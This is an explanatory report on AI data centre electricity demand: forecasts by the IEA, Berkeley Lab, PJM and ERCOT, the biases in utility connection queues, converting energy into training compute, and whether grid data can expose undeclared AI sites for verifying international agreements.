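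Construction plans are large enough to support a higher forecast. Morales reports that the IEA's November study covers 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. Those sites alone would use 438 TWh a year at full power, nearly the whole increase in the Base Case, or 219 TWh at half power. Developers will probably cancel some of them, and the IEA warns against treating lists of projects as forecasts. In the Middle East, planned sites total almost 10 GW, about ten times the region's present capacity, so cancelling just one could greatly change the regional outlook.

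### Why the ranges are not probabilities

Smith and colleagues produced each end of Berkeley Lab's range of 521 to 843 TWh by setting every uncertain assumption to its lowest or highest value at once. They call the result a "stress test" and don't assign it a probability, so it isn't a confidence interval. They think it unlikely that all the assumptions would turn out extreme in the same direction. If four independent assumptions each had a one in ten chance of being as high as the upper case assumes, the chance of all four being that high would be one in 10,000.

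The range covers only the assumptions that the lab varied, within the limits it chose, so a result outside it is not necessarily a one in 10,000 event. Idle power of 50% would push consumption above the range. A financial crisis or a long shortage of grid power, neither of which the model includes, could push consumption below it.

The IEA doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios either. Besides the Base Case, it has a "Lift-Off" case with faster AI adoption and fewer bottlenecks, a "Headwinds" case with slower adoption and weaker investment, and a "High Efficiency" case with the same demand for AI services but greater energy savings. In the 2025 version, consumption tripled by 2030 in the Lift-Off case, which implies about 1,250 TWh, and reached 670 TWh in the Headwinds case, according to the newspaper Business Recorder's report of the latter figure. The agency now thinks bottlenecks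 have made the most aggressive outcomes before 2030 less likely, but it does not say by how much.

The IEA's revisions show that it is risky to treat a projected range as containing nearly every plausible outcome. Its 2024 *World Energy Outlook* projected 405 to 685 TWh for 2030. Within months, the IEA's central projection was 945 TWh, almost 40% above the top of that range, and its pessimistic case was 670 TWh.

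## How reliable are utilities' forecasts of data centre demand?

The IEA and Berkeley Lab start their projections from chips and servers. A utility has to know how much demand will arise in its own area and when, so it works mainly from developers' requests. In the one region that has published a comparison, forecasts made this way have been reasonably accurate for the year ahead. Utilities' forecasts for the 2030s, however, include many projects that nobody will build.

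### From a request to a forecast

A developer asks the local utility for a connection of a certain size by a certain date. The request joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for a connection, while engineers study how the new load would affect the grid. The utility can then include a request for 100 MW in 2030 in its forecast for that year, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* explains.

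Utilities differ in how much of the queue they count. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the consultancy E3, describes several approaches. Georgia Power estimates each project's likely timing and size, and the chance that it will choose the utility's territory. It then simulates thousands of combinations and adds the median result to its ordinary forecast. AEP Ohio counts only customers who have signed agreements.

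In much of the United States, a grid operator then combines the forecasts of several utilities. The largest operator, PJM, covers an area from New Jersey to Chicago that includes Virginia and Ohio. Each July it asks utilities what large loads they expect, and it publishes a forecast the following January. In the latest round, PJM treated a project as "firm" only if the customer had signed a service or construction agreement, and only firm projects could affect its auctions for generating capacity (PJM, 2026). It assumed that a site would take at least three years to reach full demand and would then use 70% of its final capacity, unless there was evidence for another figure. According to the analytics firm Modo Energy, utilities asked PJM to add roughly 60 GW for 2030, and PJM accepted 34 GW.

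### Where the errors enter

Developers often request power for the same project in several places and build wherever they can get it soonest. In St. John's *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That’s a big problem*, Koomey says that a developer might approach five or more utilities. If five utilities each count the same 500 MW project in full, their forecasts total 2,500 MW. If each multiplies the project's size by a one in five chance of it being built in its area, the forecasts add up to the correct 500 MW. Georgia Power could use its probabilities to correct for duplicates in this way, but only if it knew how many other utilities each developer had approached, which developers keep secret. In 2024 Microsoft complained that Georgia Power's forecast included projects that had not yet decided on a location.

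Other requests come from speculators who hope to sell a site with a power connection but have no customer for it. According to ABC13, a company in Texas could join the queue just by filling out an information form (*As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy, grid regulators are close to a new way of vetting requests*).

Even real projects usually draw less than they request. Bessasparis and colleagues report that the Californian utility PG&E found its data centres' peak demand averaged 67% of their nameplate capacity. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues), a study by the consultancy DNV and the Texas grid operator ERCOT, found lower figures in meter readings from 54 Texas sites. After two years of operation, the highest demand a site had reached averaged 40 to 50% of its approved connection. Daily peaks averaged 20% of the connection for most of the first three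 years, then rose gradually to 30%. Only six of the sites were hyperscale AI data centres, and 13 were cryptocurrency mines, so newer AI sites may well run closer to their limits.

Start dates slip too. In the same sample, half of the cloud companies' hyperscale sites began computing within 88 days of first drawing power, but a tenth took more than 1,042 days.

Utilities also have a financial reason to accept high figures. Regulators let them recover the cost of power stations and lines from customers and earn a return on the investment, so they profit more when they build more. If the data centres never arrive, other customers may have to pay for the equipment. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) concludes that utilities have little incentive to be sceptical of requests from data centres. Regulators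 therefore have good reason to check the contracts behind a forecast, although the utility's motive does not prove that the forecast is inflated.

### Discounting a 10 GW queue

Suppose a utility has 10 GW of requests for 2030. The table applies the same discounts to these requests under low and high assumptions. The shares for duplicates, cancellations and delays are invented for illustration, because nobody has published reliable national rates.

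| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| After removing duplicates | 6 GW (40% removed) | 8 GW (20% removed) |
| After cancellations | 3 GW (half cancelled) | 6 GW (a quarter cancelled) |
| Connected by 2030 | 2 GW (a third late) | 4.8 GW (a fifth late) |
| Peak draw | 1 GW (50% of connection) | 3.2 GW (67%) |
| Average draw | 0.5 GW (25% of connection) | 2.4 GW (50%) |

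The percentages for peak draw come from the measurements in Texas and California. For average draw, 50% is Berkeley Lab's national estimate, and 25% is close to what Rosenberg and colleagues' forecast for Texas implies.

The low case uses 4.4 TWh a year and the high case 21 TWh. None of the assumptions in either case is extreme, but together they make the high forecast almost five times the low one. Treating the whole queue as constant demand would give 88 TWh.

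The steps also affect planning differently. A duplicate request never uses any power, while a delayed project may need it a year or two later. Average draw matters for fuel and sales, but the utility must build enough lines and power stations to meet the peak. If a utility has promised a customer 1 GW, it can't safely assume the customer will never use the full amount.

### Evidence of bias

Duplicates are easiest to detect when someone adds up forecasts from different regions. London Economics International did this for much of the United States and calculated that the expected data centres would need 90% of the growth in the world's supply of AI chips from 2025 to 2030, although the United States accounted for less than half of chip demand. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned the study out of concern that customers would pay for unneeded gas plants and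 pipelines. The result also depends on estimates of future chip production and of the power each chip uses, but those estimates would have to be badly wrong for a 90% share to be plausible.

Canary Media reports that the consultancy Grid Strategies compared utilities' forecasts with results from other methods, such as analysis of technological bottlenecks, and found that utilities might be overstating data centre demand by as much as 40%. Koomey (2026) is more cautious. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, written with the research group GridLab, lists inflated and duplicate requests among the "open questions". Koomey and his co-authors advise regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth.

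Individual utilities' forecasts can change quickly. Bessasparis and colleagues report that Georgia Power's expected large loads fell by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025 as projects left its pipeline. The regulator's staff said that data centres were mainly falling short of expectations because of cancellations, delays and fewer projects going ahead.

The best direct test of a short-term forecast suggests the opposite. PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026) compares its 2025 forecast with the demand utilities reported at that July's peak.

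| Zone | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mostly Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 | +12% |
| American Electric Power | 1,761 | 1,726 | −2% |
| Commonwealth Edison (Chicago area) | 546 | 623 | +14% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | −12% |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 | +8% |

PJM had published the forecast only about six months earlier, when most of these sites must already have been operating or nearly finished. The comparison therefore can't show how well PJM predicts which projects developers will build by 2030.

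PJM's January 2026 forecast cut the expected summer peak for 2028 by 4.4 GW, or 2.6%, partly because PJM vetted data centres more strictly. But it raised expected growth over the following decade from 3.1% to 3.6% a year, which would bring the peak to about 222 GW in 2036, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Contracts are scarce that far ahead, so PJM has to include uncertain projects, counting only part of their expected demand.

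### Texas's 368 GW forecast

Requests to connect large loads to the Texas grid far exceed what has been built. The queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. ERCOT (2026) reported that it had reached about 446 GW by April 2026. Projects that had not yet submitted any studies made up 321 GW of that total, and sites already operating made up 5.9 GW.

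New state rules required ERCOT to assemble a forecast from figures that utilities supplied. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) forecasts peak demand of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. The grid's record peak when ERCOT filed the forecast was 85.5 GW. Data centres made up more than 235 GW of the 2032 figure, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?*. That is more than the 207 GW that BloombergNEF forecast for data centres in the entire country in 2033.

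ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said on the day of the filing that he believed the forecast was too high. The forecast put the 2026 summer peak at about 112 GW, while ERCOT's own near-term projection was 90.5 to 98 GW, Utility Dive reported. Texas set a new record for peak demand in July 2026, but it was below 100 GW.

ERCOT proposed two ways to correct the forecast. It could scale down requests using the share of earlier computing projects that had started on time, or it could count only the large loads that qualified for "Batch Zero", the first group in a new process that studies many requests together. ERCOT preferred Batch Zero because it would lead to a transmission plan that companies could act on and the industry had examined its criteria more closely. But in August Governor Greg Abbott halted new data centre connections and ordered an audit of about 300 projects with a combined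 demand of about 200 GW. ERCOT aims to report by 10 December 2026.

The uncertainty has already disrupted planning. Regulators let ERCOT skip its May report on generating reserves and its 2026 regional transmission plan, according to ERCOT (2026).

Rosenberg and colleagues instead started their ten-year forecast from a commercial database of announced data centres. They checked a sample of projects for signs of progress and used the results to estimate how much capacity would open over the next few years. For later years, they took national forecasts and assigned Texas a share based on factors such as population, fibre-optic lines and existing data centres. They then converted capacity into demand using the readings from the 54 metered sites.

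Their base case has 42 GW of data centre capacity in the ERCOT region in 2030. If the data centres' peak demand were 40 to 50% of that, it would be 17 to 21 GW, about half the 37.9 GW that ERCOT forecast for that year in April 2025. They expect data centres to draw just 14.1 GW in 2035 during the hours when demand on the whole grid is highest.

Their method is much better than adding up the queue, because it tests projects and uses measured demand. However, the base case has capacity rising by 21 GW in 2027 alone, which is hard to believe when memory makers can supply enough for only about 25 GW of new AI servers worldwide each year. The model of Texas's share is also based on one unusual year of growth, from 2024 to 2025. The forecast for 2035 is therefore less certain than its three cases suggest.

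### Building for demand that never came

Forecasters in the late 1960s and early 1970s expected the Pacific Northwest to run seriously short of electricity by the 1980s. Demand there had grown by 7% a year for two decades, fast enough to double every ten years, and they assumed that growth would continue. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public power agency, began building five nuclear plants, financed partly by municipal bonds.

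Energy prices then rose sharply, customers used less than expected, and the agency completed only one plant. In July 1983 it said it could not repay $2.25 billion of bonds, which lost almost 90% of their value. Bessasparis, who also co-wrote the E3 paper, notes in the Bulletin article that some customers in the region still pay for the unfinished reactors through their electricity bills.

The same thing could happen on a smaller scale wherever a utility builds for data centres. Suppose a utility sells 50 TWh a year and has $3 billion of fixed costs, or 6 cents per kWh. It then spends another $500 million a year on plants and lines for data centres that are supposed to use 15 TWh. If they all arrive, fixed costs fall to 5.4 cents per kWh for every customer. If none do, fixed costs rise to 7 cents. Other customers pay less than before only if the data centres use more than 8.3 TWh, or 56% of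 the forecast.

The comparison with the 1970s has limits. Utilities can now wait longer before committing, because a gas plant takes about four years to build, while the most recent American nuclear expansion took nearly two decades. But the earlier forecasts covered demand from a whole region, whereas a single company can now remove a gigawatt from a forecast by cancelling one site.

### The danger of forecasting too little

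A forecast that is too low can leave a region short of power. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed Californian demand above what planners had prepared for, and utilities cut power to nearly half a million people over two days. Data centres could cause a similar shortage, because developers can finish a site years before a utility can finish the transmission line to serve it.

Lowering a demand forecast also makes a shortage look smaller. When PJM cut its expected peak for summer 2027 by about 4 GW, its projected reserve shortfall shrank to about 2.6 GW. If the old forecast was right, the true shortfall is more than twice as large. PJM's underestimate for July 2025 is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

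Demand is concentrated in a few places. Dominion and American Electric Power accounted for 89% of the actual demand in PJM's comparison. In *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, Koomey (2026) presents demand data for four Ohio utilities, and only AEP Ohio's show significant recent growth. Koomey lists Virginia, Texas, Georgia, California and Ohio as states where demand is growing in some areas, and says many other states have seen no growth. A national forecast could therefore be too high while a forecast for Virginia is too low. Regulators should require the strongest evidence from utilities that predict rapid growth where none has begun.

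### Making developers pay for their requests

Deposits and minimum payments discourage speculation by making a request expensive to abandon. AEP Ohio's tariff, which state regulators approved in 2025, requires data centres to pay each year for at least 85% of the energy they request, for 12 years. A customer that requests 1,000 MW but uses 500 MW would pay for 850 MW, so the rule discourages customers from exaggerating their needs or requesting power for the same project at several sites. The settlement AEP Ohio had proposed also included financial disclosures and an exit fee.

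AEP Ohio's queue fell from 30 to 13 GW after the tariff took effect. This is the clearest measured effect of any remedy, although Bessasparis and colleagues say only that the fall was "possibly" a response to the new rules. Some developers may have moved their requests to other utilities, which would improve Ohio's forecast without reducing the national total. The remaining 13 GW may also still be too high.

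In Texas, Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, requires customers of 75 MW or more to disclose duplicate requests, pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, show that they control the site and provide financial security. The state's queue of connection requests more than doubled between November 2025 and August 2026, to about 474 GW, according to Utility Dive (2026). Regulators were still writing many of the detailed rules during that period, so this growth doesn't show that the law is ineffective.

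Minimum payments can't remove the longer-term risk, because a 12-year contract covers only part of the life of a gas plant or transmission line. A utility that builds one for a data centre still has to guess who will need the power afterwards.

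## How much computing does a given amount of electricity imply?

Someone checking a training run has to estimate how much computing a site did with the electricity it used, whereas a utility has to predict how much power the site will draw in 2030. At a site full of Nvidia's H100 chips, one gigawatt-hour powers roughly 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Other reasonable assumptions can raise or lower that figure by a factor of nearly two, and newer chips soon make it out of date.

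### The conversion

Dividing a site's energy by its PUE and multiplying by the number of operations per joule gives the amount of computing:

operations = (site energy ÷ PUE) × operations per joule

operations per joule = (peak speed of a chip × share of peak achieved) ÷ equipment power per chip

Equipment power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server and by the network. The share of peak speed achieved is a different measure from the utilisation in Berkeley Lab's model. A chip can be busy all day in a training run and still reach only 40% of its peak speed, because it often waits for data from memory or from other chips.

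A US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP from 2023 until President Trump revoked it in 2025. An H100's peak speed is about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it runs at 40% of peak, it does 396 trillion, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 70 million chip-hours. If each chip accounts for 1.3 kW at the site's meter, including its server, network and cooling, the run uses about 91 GWh, which is about 0.05% of the electricity that US data centres used in 2024. Completing the run in 90 days takes about 32,500 chips and an average draw of 42 MW.

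Berkeley Lab gives a PUE of 1.145 for AI sites. At that ratio, 1.3 kW per chip at the meter leaves 1.135 kW for the equipment, which is plausible for chips in use. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research group's directory of large AI data centres, lists 340 MW of power for computing equipment ("IT power") at a site equivalent to 276,000 H100s, or about 1.2 kW per H100. That figure is capacity, so the average draw should be somewhat lower.

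In the worked example, each joule measured at the site's meter yields 0.3 trillion operations, because the chip reaches less than half its peak speed and much of the electricity goes to other equipment. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100's peak as 1.4 trillion operations per joule. Using this advertised efficiency instead would put the run's electricity use at only 20 GWh.

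The most capable models take more computing than this. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* (2025) estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its Grok 4 model, on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. On the same assumptions, the training would use 456 GWh of electricity, the equivalent of drawing 130 MW for nearly five months.

### How much the assumptions matter

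The table changes one assumption at a time for the 10²⁶ FLOP run, then three together.

| Assumption | Values tried | Energy for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of peak speed | 50% to 30% | 73–122 GWh |
| Equipment power per chip | 0.87 to 1.45 kW | 70–116 GWh |
| PUE | 1.1 to 1.4 | 88–111 GWh |
| All three together | lowest to highest energy | 54–190 GWh |
| Number format | 8-bit instead of 16-bit | 46 GWh |

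The upper value for equipment power is based on the 10.2 kW rating of an eight-chip H100 server, plus 14% for switches and other equipment outside the servers. Epoch AI took the 14% from a reference design for newer Nvidia systems. The lower value assumes that the equipment draws 60% of its rating on average, as in the earlier example of a server used for training. The PUE of 1.4 is Epoch's default for sites at full load, except those of the most efficient cloud companies. The range for the share of peak speed is the least certain because developers seldom publish that share.

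The combined extremes are unlikely because the assumptions about speed and power draw are linked. A chip running at 50% of its peak speed is heavily loaded and will probably draw more than 60% of its rated power. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data will rarely draw its full rated power.

The number format can matter more than any of the other assumptions, and Epoch AI notes that developers have been moving to lower-precision formats. An H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic at similar power, so under a rule that counts every operation equally, the same electricity would yield twice as much computing. With 8-bit arithmetic, the bottom of the combined range falls from 54 to 27 GWh.

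An inspector with a meter reading has to work backwards from electricity to computation. If a site with H100s used 91 GWh for one training run in 16-bit arithmetic, the run could have taken from 0.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the inspector couldn't tell from the reading whether it crossed 10²⁶. A reading of 20 GWh would be good evidence that it did not, and 300 GWh would be good evidence that it did, provided the inspector knows that all the energy went to that run.

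### The same run a few years later

Newer chips do more computing per joule, so the conversion from electricity to computing has to change over time. If performance per watt rises by a factor of 1.6 each year, chips do 4.1 times as much computing per joule after three years, and a run that took 91 GWh takes 22 GWh.

Most of the evidence suggests a slightly slower rate. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that leading chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year. Epoch AI also reports that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that its power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Dividing the annual growth in computing by the annual growth in power gives an efficiency gain of about 1.4 times a year. At that rate, the run would still need 33 GWh after three years, a little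 over a third of the original energy.

Computing per watt can rise faster at individual sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google's site in Nebraska has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. Computing per watt would then rise 2.7-fold in about two years, or by a factor of about 1.65 a year.

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability, without changing the number of operations per joule. The news site Aigazine reports estimates from 2025 that the number needed falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. This rate is much less certain than the rate for chips, because researchers have to infer it by comparing models that differ in several ways.

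The table combines the two effects, using the lowest of those estimates for algorithms.

| Years later | Same run, chips improve 1.4× a year | Same run, chips improve 1.6× a year | Same ability, chips improve 1.6× and algorithms 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 GWh | 91 GWh | 91 GWh |
| 1 | 65 GWh | 57 GWh | 19 GWh |
| 2 | 47 GWh | 36 GWh | 4 GWh |
| 3 | 33 GWh | 22 GWh | 0.8 GWh |

After three years, a developer could train an equally capable model with 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and less than a hundredth of the original energy, which over 90 days is an average of under 0.4 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of checking such agreements. This progress weakens any fixed limit on computing or energy, and improvements in chips weaken an energy limit further.

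Frontier training runs keep using more energy because developers have used the efficiency gains to train larger models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year and everything else stays the same, the energy per run grows about 3.6-fold a year. The power needed has grown more slowly, doubling each year as of 2025, partly because developers also train for longer.

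### Different chips at the same date

The amount of computing per megawatt also varies between sites built at about the same time. Epoch compares sites in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak speed of one H100. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses this unit to compare a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee. It puts the Ascend 910C, the main chip at the Huawei site, at 0.76 H100e, and Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5 each.

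The table below also uses three more of Epoch's 2026 directory entries, *Huawei Horinger*, *Colossus 2* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The last column is IT power divided by computing capacity.

| Site | Chips | Capacity (H100e) | IT power | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Mostly Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium2 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1.27 kW |
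| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 276,000 | 340 MW | 1.23 kW |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | Google TPUs | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.19 kW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 0.85 kW |

A watt supports about 2.5 times as much computing at Colossus 2 as at Horinger. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to US export controls. But American sites also differ from one another. New Carlisle, for example, needs about 50% more power per H100-equivalent than Colossus 2.

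The figure for Horinger is rough because Epoch had no chip count. It estimated how many chips would fill the buildings and used Huawei's sales to judge which models the chips were. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Even at the top of that range, the site would need 1.2 kW per H100e if the figure for its power is right, about 40% more than Colossus 2.

Horinger also shows how easily an outsider could overestimate a site's computing. Its four buildings with dense cooling could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch reduced this to 170 MW because one building was not yet running and only about 76% of the racks in the area were reportedly occupied. An analyst who took the full 286 MW and assumed the site used Nvidia's latest chips would estimate about 336,000 H100e, four times Epoch's figure.

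These differences could widen. Epoch projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e on 351 MW in early 2028, or 2.5 kW per H100e, which is slightly more than today. Google's Omaha site would need only 0.44 kW per H100e later that year. If an agreement between the United States and China used a single conversion factor for both countries, that factor would be badly wrong for at least one of them, and the error would grow over time.

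### Capacity and the computing that actually ran

If an operator cooperates, power gives a rough upper limit on a site's computing capacity. Suppose the operator declares 100 MW of IT power and Nvidia B300 chips. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power, the site could support about 118,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Running at 40% of peak performance for 90 days, they could do 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If the operator declared only 30,000 H100e, an inspector would have good reason to ask what the rest of the power was for.

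Epoch AI has used this kind of conversion to turn OpenAI's disclosed total power capacity into about 1.7 million H100e. The ceiling is less exact when the power figure is an outside estimate. Epoch's figures for IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. For the 100 MW site, that error alone would give a range of 84,000 to 165,000 H100e. An inspector would also have to recalculate the ceiling whenever the operator replaced its chips.

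An upper limit on capacity doesn't determine how much computing ran, because idle servers also draw power. If the 32,500 H100s in the worked example sat idle for 90 days at 20% of their servers' rated power, the site would use about 20 GWh. At 50%, the higher figure that industry experts suggested to Berkeley Lab, it would use 51 GWh, more than half the energy of the training run.

Not all the computing at a site goes to one model. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand is split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. A site with H100s that followed this split would use about 274 GWh while completing one 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Few sites will match the average, and outsiders often don't know who is using the computers.

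These uncertainties arise even when everyone is honest. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines sites that may have run undeclared computing. It finds that a power trace alone only weakly limits how much they could have run, and that the limit is much tighter when the verifier has further information.

Chip counts are one kind of further information. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and lets a verifier check it, for example by re-running some of the work. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a prohibited run. Fifty thousand H100s provide 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the verifier confirms how 85 million of those chip-hours were used, 23 million are unaccounted for. That is too few for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, which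 would need about 28 million even in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed. This calculation doesn't require the PUE or the power per chip, but it works only if the verifier can trust both the register and the count of chips.

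## Can grid data reveal an undeclared AI data centre?

A chip register misses undeclared data centres. An outsider could search for their electricity use, but grid data alone will rarely identify them. A single data centre's load is too small to notice in figures for a country or region. It is obvious in the customer's own account, but it looks much like the load of a cryptocurrency mine or a factory.

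### The signal at three levels

A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW could run about 77,000 H100s at 1.3 kW each. These chips would finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 38 days under the assumptions of the earlier worked example. The table compares the site's load with the load around it.

| Where an analyst looks | Load there | 100 MW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 470 GW on average | 0.02% |
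| New York City | 11 GW at peak | 0.9% |
| Seattle | about 1 GW on average | 10% |
| A large substation serving one site | 150 MW | 67% |

The New York figure comes from Epoch AI, and the Seattle figure from its 2025 explainer. The substation is the same size as one that serves Colossus 1 in Memphis.

National statistics are no use for finding an undeclared AI data centre. The site would use 0.88 TWh a year, and Berkeley Lab's latest revision changed its estimate for 2023 by nine times that amount, even though the equipment it counted was not hidden. Official statistics also have no separate category for data centres and combine their electricity use with that of other commercial premises, according to HEP Journals' *Inconsistent Data Center Energy Estimates Spur New Statistical Governance Framework* (2026).

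An analyst could look for an undeclared data centre by estimating all other electricity use in a region and subtracting it from the total. In New York City, a 1% error in that estimate at peak would be 110 MW, enough to hide a 100 MW data centre. PJM's forecast for July 2025 was about 600 MW too low even for data centres it knew about. In a city the size of Seattle, 100 MW of new demand would be noticeable, but the total would not show what had caused it or where.

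A large data centre on the public grid can't be hidden from its utility, which has to provide the connection and read the meter, but it may be hidden from a treaty inspector. An inspector who obtained the utility's records, through legal access or espionage, could go through the large customers one by one.

### Soviet enrichment and the Urals grid

The CIA once estimated the activity of secret plants from their electricity supply. *The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967), a declassified article, describes the agency's work on Soviet nuclear sites in the Urals. The output of a uranium enrichment plant is proportional to the power it uses, so the agency wanted to know how much power each site received. Its economists tried to subtract ordinary consumption from the region's generation. Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's grid, tried to trace the power lines instead.

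In August 1958 Reeves found a photograph of the Urals grid's control room in a Soviet magazine. A diagram of the grid covered one wall, but censors had taped over the names and meters. He recognised one hydroelectric station from the arrangement of its transmission lines, which a trade journal had published, and worked outwards from there. By his own count he used 103 items from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Pictures from spy balloons helped him locate some of the lines.

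In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July, and the pictures showed that his estimate was only about 10% too high.

The CIA already knew where the plant was, and the plant was large compared with the local grid. Someone looking for a data centre would lack both advantages. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* later put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW, so the plant's supply equalled about 15% of it.

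In a case closer to that of an undeclared data centre, Reeves calculated that an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 MW. He could not tell from that figure that the complex made and stored nuclear weapons. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls that he expected good aerial photographs of a nuclear plant to reveal its use of power and cooling water, but found that experts needed months to interpret them.

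Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, cite a different precedent, in which economists compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. That comparison tests a claim about a whole economy, so it gives little reason to think the same method could find a single building.

### What else draws steady power

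Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, whereas a data centre's demand changes little over the day. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how useful this pattern is for finding AI sites of different sizes. They find that a utility can see a site drawing 10 MW, roughly the load of 10,000 H100s, but that many other sites look similar.

A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at 335 to 1,325. That was probably an undercount even then, because it missed many companies' own sites and many in China, and the industry has grown a great deal since. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital or university campuses also run day and night.

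Smaller loads are even less distinctive. At 1 MW, a data centre resembles a large hotel, a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone exchange. At 100 kW, it is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States alone.

Wang and colleagues propose using machine learning to find unregistered data centres in electricity meter readings, and HEP Journals reports that such models can accurately separate data centres from offices, shops and homes. Those buildings are easy to tell apart from data centres because few offices or shops run all night. Anyone looking for a secret AI site would mostly have to distinguish it from mines, factories and ordinary data centres, which is harder.

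Cryptocurrency mines may be the easiest of these to rule out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that anyone can quickly check the results of mining without repeating the work. If a mine's results account for its electricity use, little electricity is left for training AI. However, this check requires the mine operator's cooperation, and the operator of a paper mill could not offer equivalent proof.

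### When most alarms are false

Suppose investigators have a list of 1,000 large, steady loads, two of which are undeclared AI data centres. Their test detects 90% of undeclared data centres and wrongly flags 5% of the other loads. On average, it would flag 1.8 undeclared data centres and about 50 other loads, so only about one in 29 flagged loads would be an undeclared AI data centre.

The next table adds a second test with the same error rates and then repeats the calculation for a list ten times as long.

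| Sites on the list | Tests | Sites flagged | Real sites among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One | 52 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | Two | 4 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | One | 502 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | Two | 27 | 1.6 |

The first test is still useful because it shortens the list from 1,000 sites to 52 and usually keeps the undeclared AI data centres. Inspectors could visit all 52, but a government that accused all 52 owners of breaking a treaty would be wrong about 50 of them. For at least half of the flagged sites to be undeclared AI data centres, a single test would need a false-alarm rate below 0.2%.

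Adding a second test removes most of the false alarms but also misses more undeclared sites. Each undeclared site has an 81% chance of being flagged by both tests, so there is about a one in three chance that at least one of the two sites goes undetected.

The figures for two tests depend on the tests' errors being independent. Koopmanschap and Barten describe power records and satellite images as independent sources. Investigators do collect them independently, but the errors they cause are not entirely independent. An ordinary data centre has a steady load and looks like an AI data centre from above, so it could easily trigger a false alarm in both tests.

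### Satellite images and permits

Epoch AI's catalogue of large AI data centres is the best public evidence of how much outsiders can find. It launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. In late November 2026 it listed 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that by 3 December 2026 the catalogue covered 46% of delivered capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%.

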